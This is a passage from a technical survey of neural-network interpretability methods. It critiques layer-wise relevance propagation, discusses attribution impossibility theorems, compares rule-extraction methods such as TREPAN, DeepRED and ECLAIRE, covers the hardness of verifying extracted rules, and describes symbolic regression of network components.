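| 0-rule in the fully connected layers, α1β0 or α2β1 below | Coarse location only in VGG-16, mostly lost in ResNet-50 |

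The last row is the kind of combination Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend. In VGG-16, the 0-rule near the output can determine which areas of the image receive more relevance. Within each area, the convolutional layers produce the same fine detail for every class. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few steps mix positions from across the whole image.

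Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ-rule. The theorem does not cover it because it can pass on negative shares, but the result for α2β1 suggests that negative shares alone may not be enough. A large γ makes the rule nearly the same as α1β0. The methods for language models in the previous section mostly use the 0-rule or the ε-rule in linear layers, so this criticism largely does not apply to them. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, also passed. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the rest.

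Gu and colleagues proposed a repair that leaves the rules as they are. Contrastive LRP computes the usual heatmap R for "zebra" and a second one, R_dual, for "not a zebra", and keeps what is left after subtraction:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Contrastive LRP produces the second heatmap either by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights for "zebra". Subtracting this heatmap from the first removes whatever the two share, including bright edges that attract relevance for any class. In the paper's tests, contrastive LRP located objects better than ordinary LRP.

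Subtraction can only recover a difference that remains in the lower layers. In the example with two units, subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves 0.3 after one layer and about 0.002 after five. Sixt and colleagues therefore consider the underlying problem unsolved. A user who wants to know why a network chose one class over another should probably use a rule whose scores still depend on the class in the lower layers.

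### A test with known answers

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, which Arras and colleagues published in 2022, seemed to contradict all this, because the α1β0 rule did particularly well on it. The benchmark uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as spheres and cubes. Each question about a scene comes with an outline of the object it concerns, and a good heatmap should fall inside that outline. The test assumes that a network which answers correctly has used that object. This assumption is safer here than with photographs, where the background often reveals the answer. Arras and colleagues suggested that the rank-one problem might matter only in networks with very many layers.

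Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the experiment with a network of the same type. Their network answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3 percent for the original. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the right answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" in place of "cube". The heatmaps for the two answers looked the same. When they changed the question instead, the heatmap highlighted other objects.

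The network's design explains both results. It forms every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid, 4,096 in all, and attaches the question to each. Pairs that match the question presumably produce stronger activations, so they receive more relevance whichever answer the user wants explained. The heatmap shows which object the question is about, which is what the benchmark rewards.

Some similarity between the heatmaps for "cube" and "sphere" is reasonable, since the evidence for one and against the other lies in the same object. But the α1β0 rule produces no negative scores, so it can't mark evidence against an answer. If someone retrained the last layers to call every cube a sphere, the heatmap would look the same as before.

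This also helps explain how a method can fail the scrambled-weights test but pass pixel-flipping. Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and hiding it lowers the score of the predicted class. A method that marks the main object for every class will therefore still pass pixel-flipping.

### Flaws in the scrambling test

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change. Their first objection concerns SSIM. One of its factors is

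(2·σ_AB + C2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C2 is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method appears to respond strongly to the weights. A random number generator would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

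Scrambling also changes the network less than expected. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it, so its relevance should stay near zero when later layers are scrambled. Skip connections also carry activations around a scrambled layer. In a ResNet-34 with one scrambled layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also have stayed similar.

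Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to dominate after scrambling. Suppose each activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in a second group of the same size. With random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a positive sum than the stronger group, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues.

They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights, but cannot rank the methods that do. This is sound, but it leaves the case against α1β0 largely intact. Sixt and colleagues got almost identical heatmaps when they changed the class being explained and left the weights alone, so skip connections and surviving activations cannot explain the similarity. Their cosine measurement does not use SSIM either. The reply is a better defense of the combined rules, whose heatmaps change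 moderately, which may be appropriate.

Later summaries have blurred these distinctions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists LRP as passing the scrambling test without specifying which LRP rule.

### Gaps in the deep Taylor derivation

LRP's defenders often cite deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the α1β0 rule from the Taylor expansion, as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf criticize this derivation in four steps.

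1. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the same ReLUs are on. Treating each layer separately does not enlarge this region.
2. Nothing in the propagation rules keeps the root points inside it. In an untrained network with three layers, only 38.7 percent of the γ-rule's root points (with γ = 1) had the same gradient as the input. Another measurement found that 13.85 percent gave exactly the same output as the input, so they cannot explain where that output came from.
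3. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point. This is essentially the noisy method it was supposed to improve on.
4. If the root points move with the input, the result also depends on how they move. The theory places almost no limits on this, so a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

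The small network meets the condition in the first step because its root points for the input (3, 2), which are (2, 2) for h1 and (0, 0) for h3, lie on the edge of the region where x1 is larger. But the condition still leaves many root points to choose from, and the choice changes the relevance scores. Any point (t, t) is a root point of h1, and expanding around it gives x1 a relevance of 0.5·(3 − t) and x2 a relevance of 0.5·(t − 2).

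| Root point of h1 | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0.5 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 0.5. The last row assigns all of a unit's relevance to x2, even though x2 inhibits that unit, and nothing in the derivation rules this out.

Gu and colleagues had objected earlier that the theory treats a unit's relevance as equal to its activation, which is false below the last layer. This objection overstates the assumption, since Montavon and colleagues allow relevance to be the activation times a constant factor. But the factor was not constant in the small network.

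A rule can be useful even if its derivation is faulty, and Bach and colleagues originally introduced these rules without a derivation. The criticism does mean that each rule has to be judged by tests. It is strongest against α1β0, which also has the worst test results.

### What scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores can answer a practical question about a network, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased a little. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

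- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linear:** if f is a sum of separate functions, f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, have both properties. Suppose that a user sees only the scores and must decide between two behaviours near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Let p be the lowest chance of a correct answer among all networks that rise, and q the lowest chance among all that fall. For any way of deciding,

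p + q ≤ 1

No use of the scores can guarantee a better total than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies away from x and that the networks can form piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

Two functions of a single input show how the proof works:

f(x) = x
g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, 3x − 6)

The functions f and g both equal 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method gives x = 3 a score of 3 for both functions. Yet at x = 3, f is rising and g is falling. Completeness makes the score depend only on the function's values at the input and the baseline, however the function behaves in between.

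LRP does not fit the two definitions, because it has no explicit baseline and its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. But the argument still applies to some of its rules. The α1β0 rule gives x a relevance of 3 in both networks above, so the score does not show whether the output rises or falls with x. The 0-rule gives the right signs, 3 for f and −3 for g, but it gets the −3 by leaving a relevance of 6 with the bias. If the user returns that 6 to the input to restore conservation, as Bach and colleagues suggest, the score for g becomes 3 again.

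*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves a more basic conflict between giving a score of zero to features that have no effect and requiring scores to add up to the output. If a function always outputs 5, no feature has any effect, so every score should be zero, yet the scores must total 5. LRP must therefore either credit irrelevant inputs or let biases absorb relevance and give up strict conservation.

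SHAP has both of the properties required by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, and still cannot answer the question. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that description. It concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete. The computer proof checker Lean has verified the argument. The result limits what users can learn about the data from a ranking, but a user who wants to explain one network can give up stability across models.

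Since p and q describe the worst case, the methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests, both at predicting whether the output would rise or fall and at detecting whether it was sensitive to a feature. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data, because these questions are about small changes. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method they tried performed close to chance. They did not test LRP, and people normally read heatmaps by region, so the image results provide little evidence about whether LRP can locate an object.

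Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions of this kind by changing the features and running the network again. Suppose a user wants to know whether altering ten watermark pixels by up to 5 percent can move an output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time and never report one that is not there.

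## How are if-then rules extracted from a trained network, and how far can they be trusted?

A relevance score leaves users to guess what the network would do with a different input. An if-then rule covers every input that meets its conditions, so anyone can test it by running the network. If the question is whether the small network's output exceeds 3, the exact rule is

IF x1 > 3 OR x2 > 3 THEN yes, otherwise no

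because the output is the larger of the two inputs. Most extraction methods produce rules like this one, in which each condition compares a single number with a threshold.

A rule set's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, and its accuracy is the share on which it gives the right answer. A rule set that corrects some of the network's mistakes is a more accurate classifier, but it explains the network less well because its fidelity is lower.

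Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, group rule-extraction methods using a division that Andrews and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. Decompositional methods extract rules from the network's weights and hidden units. Pedagogical methods query the network and learn rules only from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two.

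### Rules that count conditions

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extract rules mainly from the weights. They built their networks from existing biological rules, so each hidden unit initially stood for a named condition, and training adjusted the weights. Their method assumes that training leaves these meanings intact and that every unit's activation is close to 0 (off) or 1 (on). A unit can then be treated as turning on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold.

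Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs that was enough to switch a unit on. The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, and the resulting rules are repetitive. If any three of four equally weighted conditions are enough, the search returns four rules, when the single rule "3 of these 4" would cover them all. Towell and Shavlik look for such M-of-N rules directly, in six steps.

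1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that never decide whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the first three steps may have disturbed them.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with its threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify the result to "M of these N".

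One example has seven links, three with a weight of about 6.1 and four with a weight of about 1.1. Suppose the threshold is 11. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy links alone reach 12.2. The light links therefore never affect the result, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. The first was to recognize promoters, the short sequences at which a cell starts to read a gene. The method reduced a network with 3,000 links to nine rules, while a search for sufficient sets typically gave 322. The nine rules also showed that the trained network no longer used the condition about the twist of the DNA from the biologists' original rules. The second problem was to find the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA.

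On the training examples, the M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99 percent for promoters and 93 percent for the boundaries. On new examples, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. But where a network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for the boundaries. Both figures rest on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on these examples. Still, they suggest that fidelity is a weak measure when a network is nearly always right, since rules can then score well by being right too. A user looking for the network's faults needs rules that make the same mistakes. Towell and Shavlik wanted better biological rules, so for them it was an advantage that extraction removed some of the network's overfitting.

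Other tests used concepts whose true rules were known. Each network started with a slightly wrong version of those rules and was trained on examples before rules were extracted from it. When the network learned the concept, the method usually recovered the true rules exactly. One concept was "exactly two of these six conditions hold". Expressing it takes 15 ordinary if-then rules of six conditions each, but only one rule if the format allows counting how many conditions hold. The size of a rule set therefore depends on the rule format as well as on the network.

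The assumption that units are on or off does not suit modern networks, whose ReLU units can have any activation from zero upwards. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues class M-of-N extraction as eclectic, and also object that such methods need a network with one hidden layer or control over its training.

### A tree grown from questions

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any classifier. It builds a decision tree of yes-or-no tests, and each path from top to bottom is one rule.

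1. Label the training inputs with the network's answers and put them all in a single leaf.
2. If a leaf has too few inputs for a reliable choice, generate more that satisfy the tests leading to it, and ask the network to label them.
3. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the network's answers. The test may be an M-of-N condition.
4. Move on to the leaf where a split could help most. TREPAN estimates this by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
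5. Stop when the leaves are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

For the small network, a perfect tree first tests whether x1 exceeds 3. If it does, the answer is yes; otherwise, the tree tests whether x2 exceeds 3. With M-of-N tests, a single split on "at least 1 of {x1 > 3, x2 > 3}" is enough.

The choice of inputs matters more than the choice of tree. Suppose that in the training data x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 6, and x2 evenly between 0 and x1. The rule "x1 > 3" then has perfect fidelity, because the network outputs the larger input, which is always x1. Over all pairs of inputs between 0 and 6, the rule is wrong a quarter of the time. At (1, 4), for example, the network outputs 4, but the rule classifies the output as 3 or less.

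Generated queries can reveal this mistake. If a program draws each feature separately from its distribution in the data, as TREPAN does at the top of the tree, it breaks the link between x1 and x2. About 8 percent of the inputs it generates will then have x1 at or below 3 and x2 above it, a combination that never occurred in the data. If x2 cannot exceed x1 in reality, the shorter rule is all a user needs, and the extra test only describes how the network treats impossible cases.

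### Working back through the layers

DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) was the first well-known method to apply the decompositional approach to networks with many layers, and it starts from the output.

1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules.
2. For each condition in these rules, fit another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
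3. Substitute the new rules for the old conditions, and continue down to the inputs.

The small network has only one hidden layer, and a possible first rule is

IF h1 > 1 AND h3 > 5 THEN yes

This rule is sound, because the output is then more than (1 + 5)/2 = 3. DeepRED next fits one tree for "h1 > 1" and another for "h3 > 5", both using x1 and x2. If each tree gives three rules, the substitution combines every rule from the first tree with every rule from the second, which makes nine rules. A premise with four conditions would give 81 rules, and in a deeper network each of those rules would go through the same process again.

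ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this growth. It fits a separate tree for each hidden layer to predict the network's final answer, instead of working through the layers in sequence. It then replaces each rule's whole premise at once. In the example, a single tree predicts from x1 and x2 whether "h1 > 1 AND h3 > 5" is true, so the number of rules stays at three. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and combines their predictions by voting. Its running time is polynomial in the amount of data and the size of the network, while DeepRED's can be exponential.

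Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a simple pedagogical method that fits one tree to the network's outputs on the training inputs. The table gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | One tree from the network's answers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features among ten | 53%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
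| Breast cancer subtype | 93%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| 26 letters | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but its advantage over the single tree is much smaller. On three of the five tasks, it produces two to ten times as many rules as the tree for a gain of at most two percentage points, and on the letters it does worse than the tree. A variant described as eclectic, which also fits a tree to the input features, improved the letters result to 64.7 percent with 1,842 rules.

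The exception is XOR, where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Neither feature alone helps predict the answer, so a tree has no good first test, and with 1,000 examples the single tree stopped growing immediately. The network's hidden units had already combined the two features, which made the task easy for a tree that took those units as inputs. More examples would also help the single tree. TREPAN generates its own queries and so can get as many examples as it needs, but the comparison did not include it.

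Hidden layers can also make a simple rule harder to find. The small network's exact rule has two conditions on the inputs, but in terms of the hidden units, the answer is yes when h1 + h2 + h3 exceeds 6. Thresholds on single activations can only approximate that sum. At (3.2, 2.4), for instance, h1 is 0.8 and h3 is 5.6. The output of 3.2 exceeds 3, so the answer is yes, but the sound rule above does not cover this input.

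### A program that keeps the layers

Like DeepRED, *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) fits trees backwards from the output, but it avoids DeepRED's growing combinations by leaving out the substitution. It keeps each condition on a hidden unit as a separate statement in a logic program, so the program's size grows only in proportion to the network's. The program is an answer set program, in which "not p" means that nothing in the program establishes p.

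They demonstrate the method on a network trained on the four input pairs of XOR, with two hidden layers. The extracted program amounts to this:

- The answer is 0 if unit 0 in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37, and otherwise 1.
- That unit is at most −0.37 if unit 1 in the first hidden layer is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
- Unit 1 is at most 0.22 if both inputs are at most 0, and above 0.75 if both inputs are above 0.

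A reader can follow how the first layer detects that the inputs agree and how the second passes this on. The program is right on all four training inputs but can disagree with the network on others. The network's output changes continuously, so if it answers 1 for (0, 1), it must also answer 1 when the first input is very slightly above 0. The program answers 0 there because both inputs are above 0. The method chooses thresholds that separate the training examples, but it doesn't ensure that they match the points where the network changes its answer.

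In larger tests on XOR with ten features, networks with one hidden layer were 95.1 to 96.3 percent accurate and the programs 92.6 to 94 percent. On a harder version with three relevant features, the networks scored 90.3 to 92.3 percent and the programs 80.7 to 83.4 percent. Trieu and Son call the ratio of these accuracies fidelity, but two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. A network with 96.3 percent accuracy and a program with 94 percent may disagree on 2.3 to 9.7 percent of inputs.

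The programs were more consistent than ECLAIRE's rules, whose accuracy for one network design ranged from about 65 to 99.5 percent across five splits of the data. In the harder task, only a few of the 128 hidden units appeared often in the program, so Trieu and Son trained a network with ten units, which did equally well. Both datasets are artificial, and the method has not yet been tested on images.

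### A rule for one decision

Anchors, a method published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2018, explains a single answer rather than the whole network. It looks for a short list of conditions that hold for the given input and almost guarantee the network's answer. The precision of such a rule is the probability that the answer stays the same when the program redraws all the other features at random. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet the conditions. The search starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time, querying the network to estimate precision until a rule exceeds a set level, such as 95 percent, with high confidence. Among the rules that pass, it selects the one with the widest coverage.

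Suppose the question is whether the small network's output exceeds 3, and both inputs are drawn evenly from 0 to 6. At (4, 1), the anchor is "x1 > 3", with 100 percent precision and 50 percent coverage. At (2, 1), the output does not exceed 3, but "x1 ≤ 3" alone has only 50 percent precision because x2 may still exceed 3, so the anchor needs both "x1 ≤ 3" and "x2 ≤ 3" and covers 25 percent of inputs.

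If the program instead draws inputs from data in which x1 is always the larger, "x1 ≤ 3" has a precision of 100 percent on its own. An anchor depends on the sampled inputs as much as a global rule does. It has a measured precision, which a heatmap lacks, but gives no information about inputs that don't meet its conditions.

### Naming the filters of an image network

NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, bases its rules' conditions on the filters in the last convolutional layer instead of on single pixels. Conditions on single pixels make useless rules for photographs because an object such as a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Each filter produces a map showing where its pattern occurs.

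1. Run the training images through the network and reduce each filter's map to one number that measures its overall strength.
2. Set a threshold for each filter, based on the mean and the standard deviation of its strength over these images, and record whether the filter is on or off in each image.
3. Learn rules, with exceptions, that predict the class from these on–off values.
4. Name each filter in the rules. To do this, take the images that excite it most and find the type of object whose outline, as drawn by annotators, overlaps most with the area where the filter responds.

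Suppose step 3 gives the rule "bathroom if filter 12 is on, unless filter 40 is on". If step 4 labels filter 12 "sink" and filter 40 "bed", the rule becomes "bathroom if there is a sink, unless there is a bed". This reads like a person's reasoning, mostly because of the names.

Filter names can be wrong in several ways. Annotators outline only the objects on their list, so a filter for taps may get the name "sink". A filter for white tiles could get the same name if sinks usually stand in front of tiles. The images that activate a filter most strongly may show only part of what it responds to, as with InceptionV1's supposed detector of cats and cars. Negative conditions are even riskier, because "no bed" means only that a filter stayed below its threshold, which can also happen when the bed is small or partly hidden.

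Fidelity cannot detect any of these errors, because renaming "sink" to any other word leaves every prediction unchanged. A better test is to edit the sink out of the picture and see whether the filter switches off. Even with perfect names, the rules describe only the steps after the last convolutional layer, so they do not explain how the network recognizes a sink.

### The price of higher fidelity

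The small network also shows why rule sets grow. Take a different question, whether h3 exceeds 6. Since h3 is x1 + x2, the boundary between yes and no is a diagonal line, while a rule such as "IF x1 > 3 AND x2 > 3 THEN yes" covers a rectangle. Several rectangles can fill the area beyond the diagonal only like a flight of steps. For inputs between 0 and 6, the best k rules that never answer yes by mistake have a fidelity of

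1 − 1/(2(k + 1))

| Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 49 | 99% |
| 499 | 99.9% |

Even with only two inputs, each tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as many rules. A larger rule set does not guarantee fidelity, though, as DeepRED's thousands of rules show. Some rules also contribute very little. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left out half of ECLAIRE's training data, the number of rules fell by roughly half, but fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point.

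Richer conditions can shorten the list of rules. If a rule may test a sum, "IF x1 + x2 > 6 THEN yes" is exact. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses conditions of this type, each checking whether a weighted sum of features lies between two limits. On the MAGIC telescope data, it used 44 rules, compared with 396 for ECLAIRE, with almost the same accuracy (84.4 and 84.6 percent).

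The comparison flatters the new method somewhat. Each of its conditions combines up to three features, so it is harder to read than a single threshold, and a small decision tree handles the inputs that no rule covers. The rules also describe a network that Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained with special curved activation functions, whose shape supplies the limits. Someone who already has an ordinary ReLU network would get rules for a substitute. Fidelity was 91.8 percent with 44 rules and 94.6 percent with only 24, although the smaller set was less accurate, which suggests that the figure counts only inputs that a rule covers. (The paper's table lists ECLAIRE's fidelity as 89.4 percent, while ECLAIRE's own paper reports 87.4.)

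Researchers have seldom studied how many rules a person can use. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and found few experiments with people. They stress that how understandable rules are depends on their number and length, their logical form and the names of the conditions. Of the 273 studies, 79 extract knowledge from trained networks. Since 2020, the field has turned towards networks with symbolic parts built in, where the rules are part of the computation and fidelity is less of a problem.

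### Fidelity on which inputs?

Almost every fidelity figure comes from a sample of inputs, usually held-out examples from the same dataset. If the rules and the network agree on all of n random inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of inputs from the same source, or 0.3 percent when n is 1,000. This calculation does not show where the remaining disagreements are, and it does not hold for inputs from a different source. In the data where x1 is always the larger, even a million test inputs would not reveal the error in the rule "x1 > 3".

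A high percentage may also mean little when one class is much more common than the others. In a second breast cancer task, 91.3 percent of the samples belonged to one class. The network was right 91.2 percent of the time and ECLAIRE's rules 88.9 percent. Always predicting the common class would have been more accurate than either. On such data, separate figures for each class, and for the network's mistakes, are more useful than one overall percentage.

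To test what happens when the inputs change, Gamal El-Din and colleagues extracted rules that predict income from Californian data for 2018 and applied them to three other states. Accuracy fell from 78.6 to 73.2 percent for the rules with their fallback tree, and from 80.9 to 74.5 percent for the network they came from. The similar declines are encouraging, but they do not show whether the rules and the network still agreed case by case. The share of inputs that the rules covered also fell, from 90.1 to 85.8 percent. A user can monitor this share without knowing the right answers, so a drop may be a sign that the data have changed.

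### The cost of certainty

The alternative to sampling is to prove that a rule holds for every possible input. Consider the claim "IF x1 ≤ 3 THEN the output is at most 3". A program can check it separately for each on–off pattern of the ReLUs. With h1 off and the other two on, the output is

((x2 − x1) + (x1 + x2)) / 2 = x2

A counterexample with this pattern needs x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 3 and x2 ≥ x1. A computer can solve these linear conditions quickly, and (1, 4) satisfies them. If no pattern had a solution, the claim would be proved. Checking every pattern is hard because the number of patterns can double with every additional ReLU.

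*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no method can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof converts a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable, so a fast method for checking rules could also be used to solve all such puzzles quickly.

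The result covers rules with thresholds on single inputs, rules with weighted sums and M-of-N rules, so using a simpler form of rule does not remove the difficulty. It also covers rules of the form "if this input goes up, the output does not go down". But the result describes the worst case, and GPT-6 Astra's exact answers about six-layer networks suggest that many actual networks may be much easier to check.

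Wurm also considers sets of threshold rules independently of any given network. A set is consistent if some ReLU network could satisfy all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for each input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard, so a user may be unable to tell whether a long list of rules contradicts itself.

Rules are still easier to check than the network they were extracted from. Gamal El-Din and colleagues added noise of up to 5 percent of each feature's standard deviation to inputs that their rules covered and classified correctly. They could prove that no such noise would change the rules' answer for 42.7 percent of these inputs. For the network, the figure was 16 percent. This is a good reason to use the rules in place of the network, but it gives no assurance about the network itself, because a proof about the rules applies to the network only where the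 two agree.

Another of Wurm's theorems limits what threshold rules can express. If a finite, consistent set of them determines a ReLU network's numerical output for every input, the network must be constant. Each rule confines the output to a fixed range over some region, so wherever the output varies within a region, another network can vary slightly differently and still satisfy every rule. The theorem does not affect yes-or-no answers, and two conditions are enough to determine whether the small network's output exceeds 3. But no finite set of threshold rules can specify that the output is the larger of the two inputs. That requires a conclusion that refers to the inputs themselves, such as "output x1", which is already a formula.

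## Can a network's computation be written as a formula, an automaton or a program?

The formula max(x1, x2) describes the small network's output exactly. Automata extend such exact descriptions to sequences of any length, and programs add variables and arithmetic. But there are far too many possible formulas and programs to search them all.

### Equations for a network's inner functions

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of inputs and outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to parts of trained networks using PySR, a program that searches by imitating natural selection.

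1. Start several separate populations of equations.
2. Draw a few equations from one population and usually pick the fittest, where fitness combines accuracy and simplicity.
3. Copy the winner and change, add or remove one part, or swap parts with another good equation.
4. From time to time, simplify the equations, tune their constants and move some of them to other populations.
5. Keep the most accurate equation at each level of complexity, which is the number of operations, variables and constants it contains.

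PySR then selects the equation that most reduces the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. The table shows some candidate equations for the small network when both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 6.

| Equation | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| max(x1, x2) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 + 0.5·(x1 + x2) | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5·(x1 + x2 + \|x1 − x2\|) | 10 | 0 |

Two of these are exact. The longer of the two also follows the network's steps, but a search that rewards simplicity would return the shorter one. The result also depends on which operations the user allows. SymTorch's default set is addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential. All of these are smooth, so no formula made from them can reproduce the sharp bend where x1 equals x2.

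The number of candidate equations grows exponentially with the number of variables, which rules out a direct search for most whole networks. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoided this by fitting equations separately to the functions inside a graph network, a type of network suited to systems of interacting particles. One function computes a "message" for each pair of particles, the network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second function turns the sum into an acceleration. If each function has a billion candidate equations, a joint search would have to cover 10^18 combinations, but two separate searches would cover only two billion equations.

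The messages represented forces only in networks designed to keep the messages small. In ordinary networks with 100 numbers per message, the true forces explained at most 4 percent of the variation in the main message components. When each message had only as many numbers as the space had dimensions, the forces explained at least 94 percent. A penalty on large messages worked equally well for springs and for forces that fall with distance, but hardly at all for electric charges. Symbolic regression recovered several of the correct force laws from the networks with compact messages.

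Cranmer and colleagues then studied a problem with no known formula: predicting how much denser than average a clump of dark matter is from its neighbours. The search produced

density excess ≈ C1 + e / (C2 + C3·M)
e = Σ_j (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6·r_j)^C7)

where M is the clump's mass, M_j and r_j are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the C's are constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In another test, they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training. On these, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's only 0.0892, although the network had been more accurate on the training data.

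This makes the formula a better description of the physics than the network is, but it also makes the two disagree about dense clumps. The researchers had refitted the formula's constants to the data, so it describes dark matter better but doesn't necessarily describe the network better. Tan and colleagues report a similar result for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Equations fitted to part of a network predicted 200 new trajectories much better than the network did.

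A network can also predict well without containing the expected law. Tan and colleagues cite Vafa and others, who in 2025 trained transformers on planetary motion. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law of gravitation.

For language models, the equations are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted an equation to its answers:

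x0·x1 + x1 / (1.66 − 31.3·sin(x0))

They interpret the second term as a systematic error, but the sine of a three-digit number is an unlikely step in multiplication, so the term may simply be fitted to scattered mistakes. The correct equation, x0·x1, was also among the candidates, but the scoring formula ranked the longer one higher.

They also replaced whole MLP blocks of the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compressed each block's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted eight equations. Replacing the four blocks that mattered least raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 3 points and made the model 9.8 percent faster. Compression without equations raised perplexity nearly as much, so most of the increase came from discarding dimensions. The equations explain little to a reader who does not know what the 32 compressed variables stand for.

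### Automata learned by asking questions

An equation has a fixed number of inputs, but many networks read sequences. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and after each symbol updates its state, which is a list of numbers. The small network becomes recurrent if we feed its output back in as x1 and supply the next number as x2. It then returns the largest number so far.

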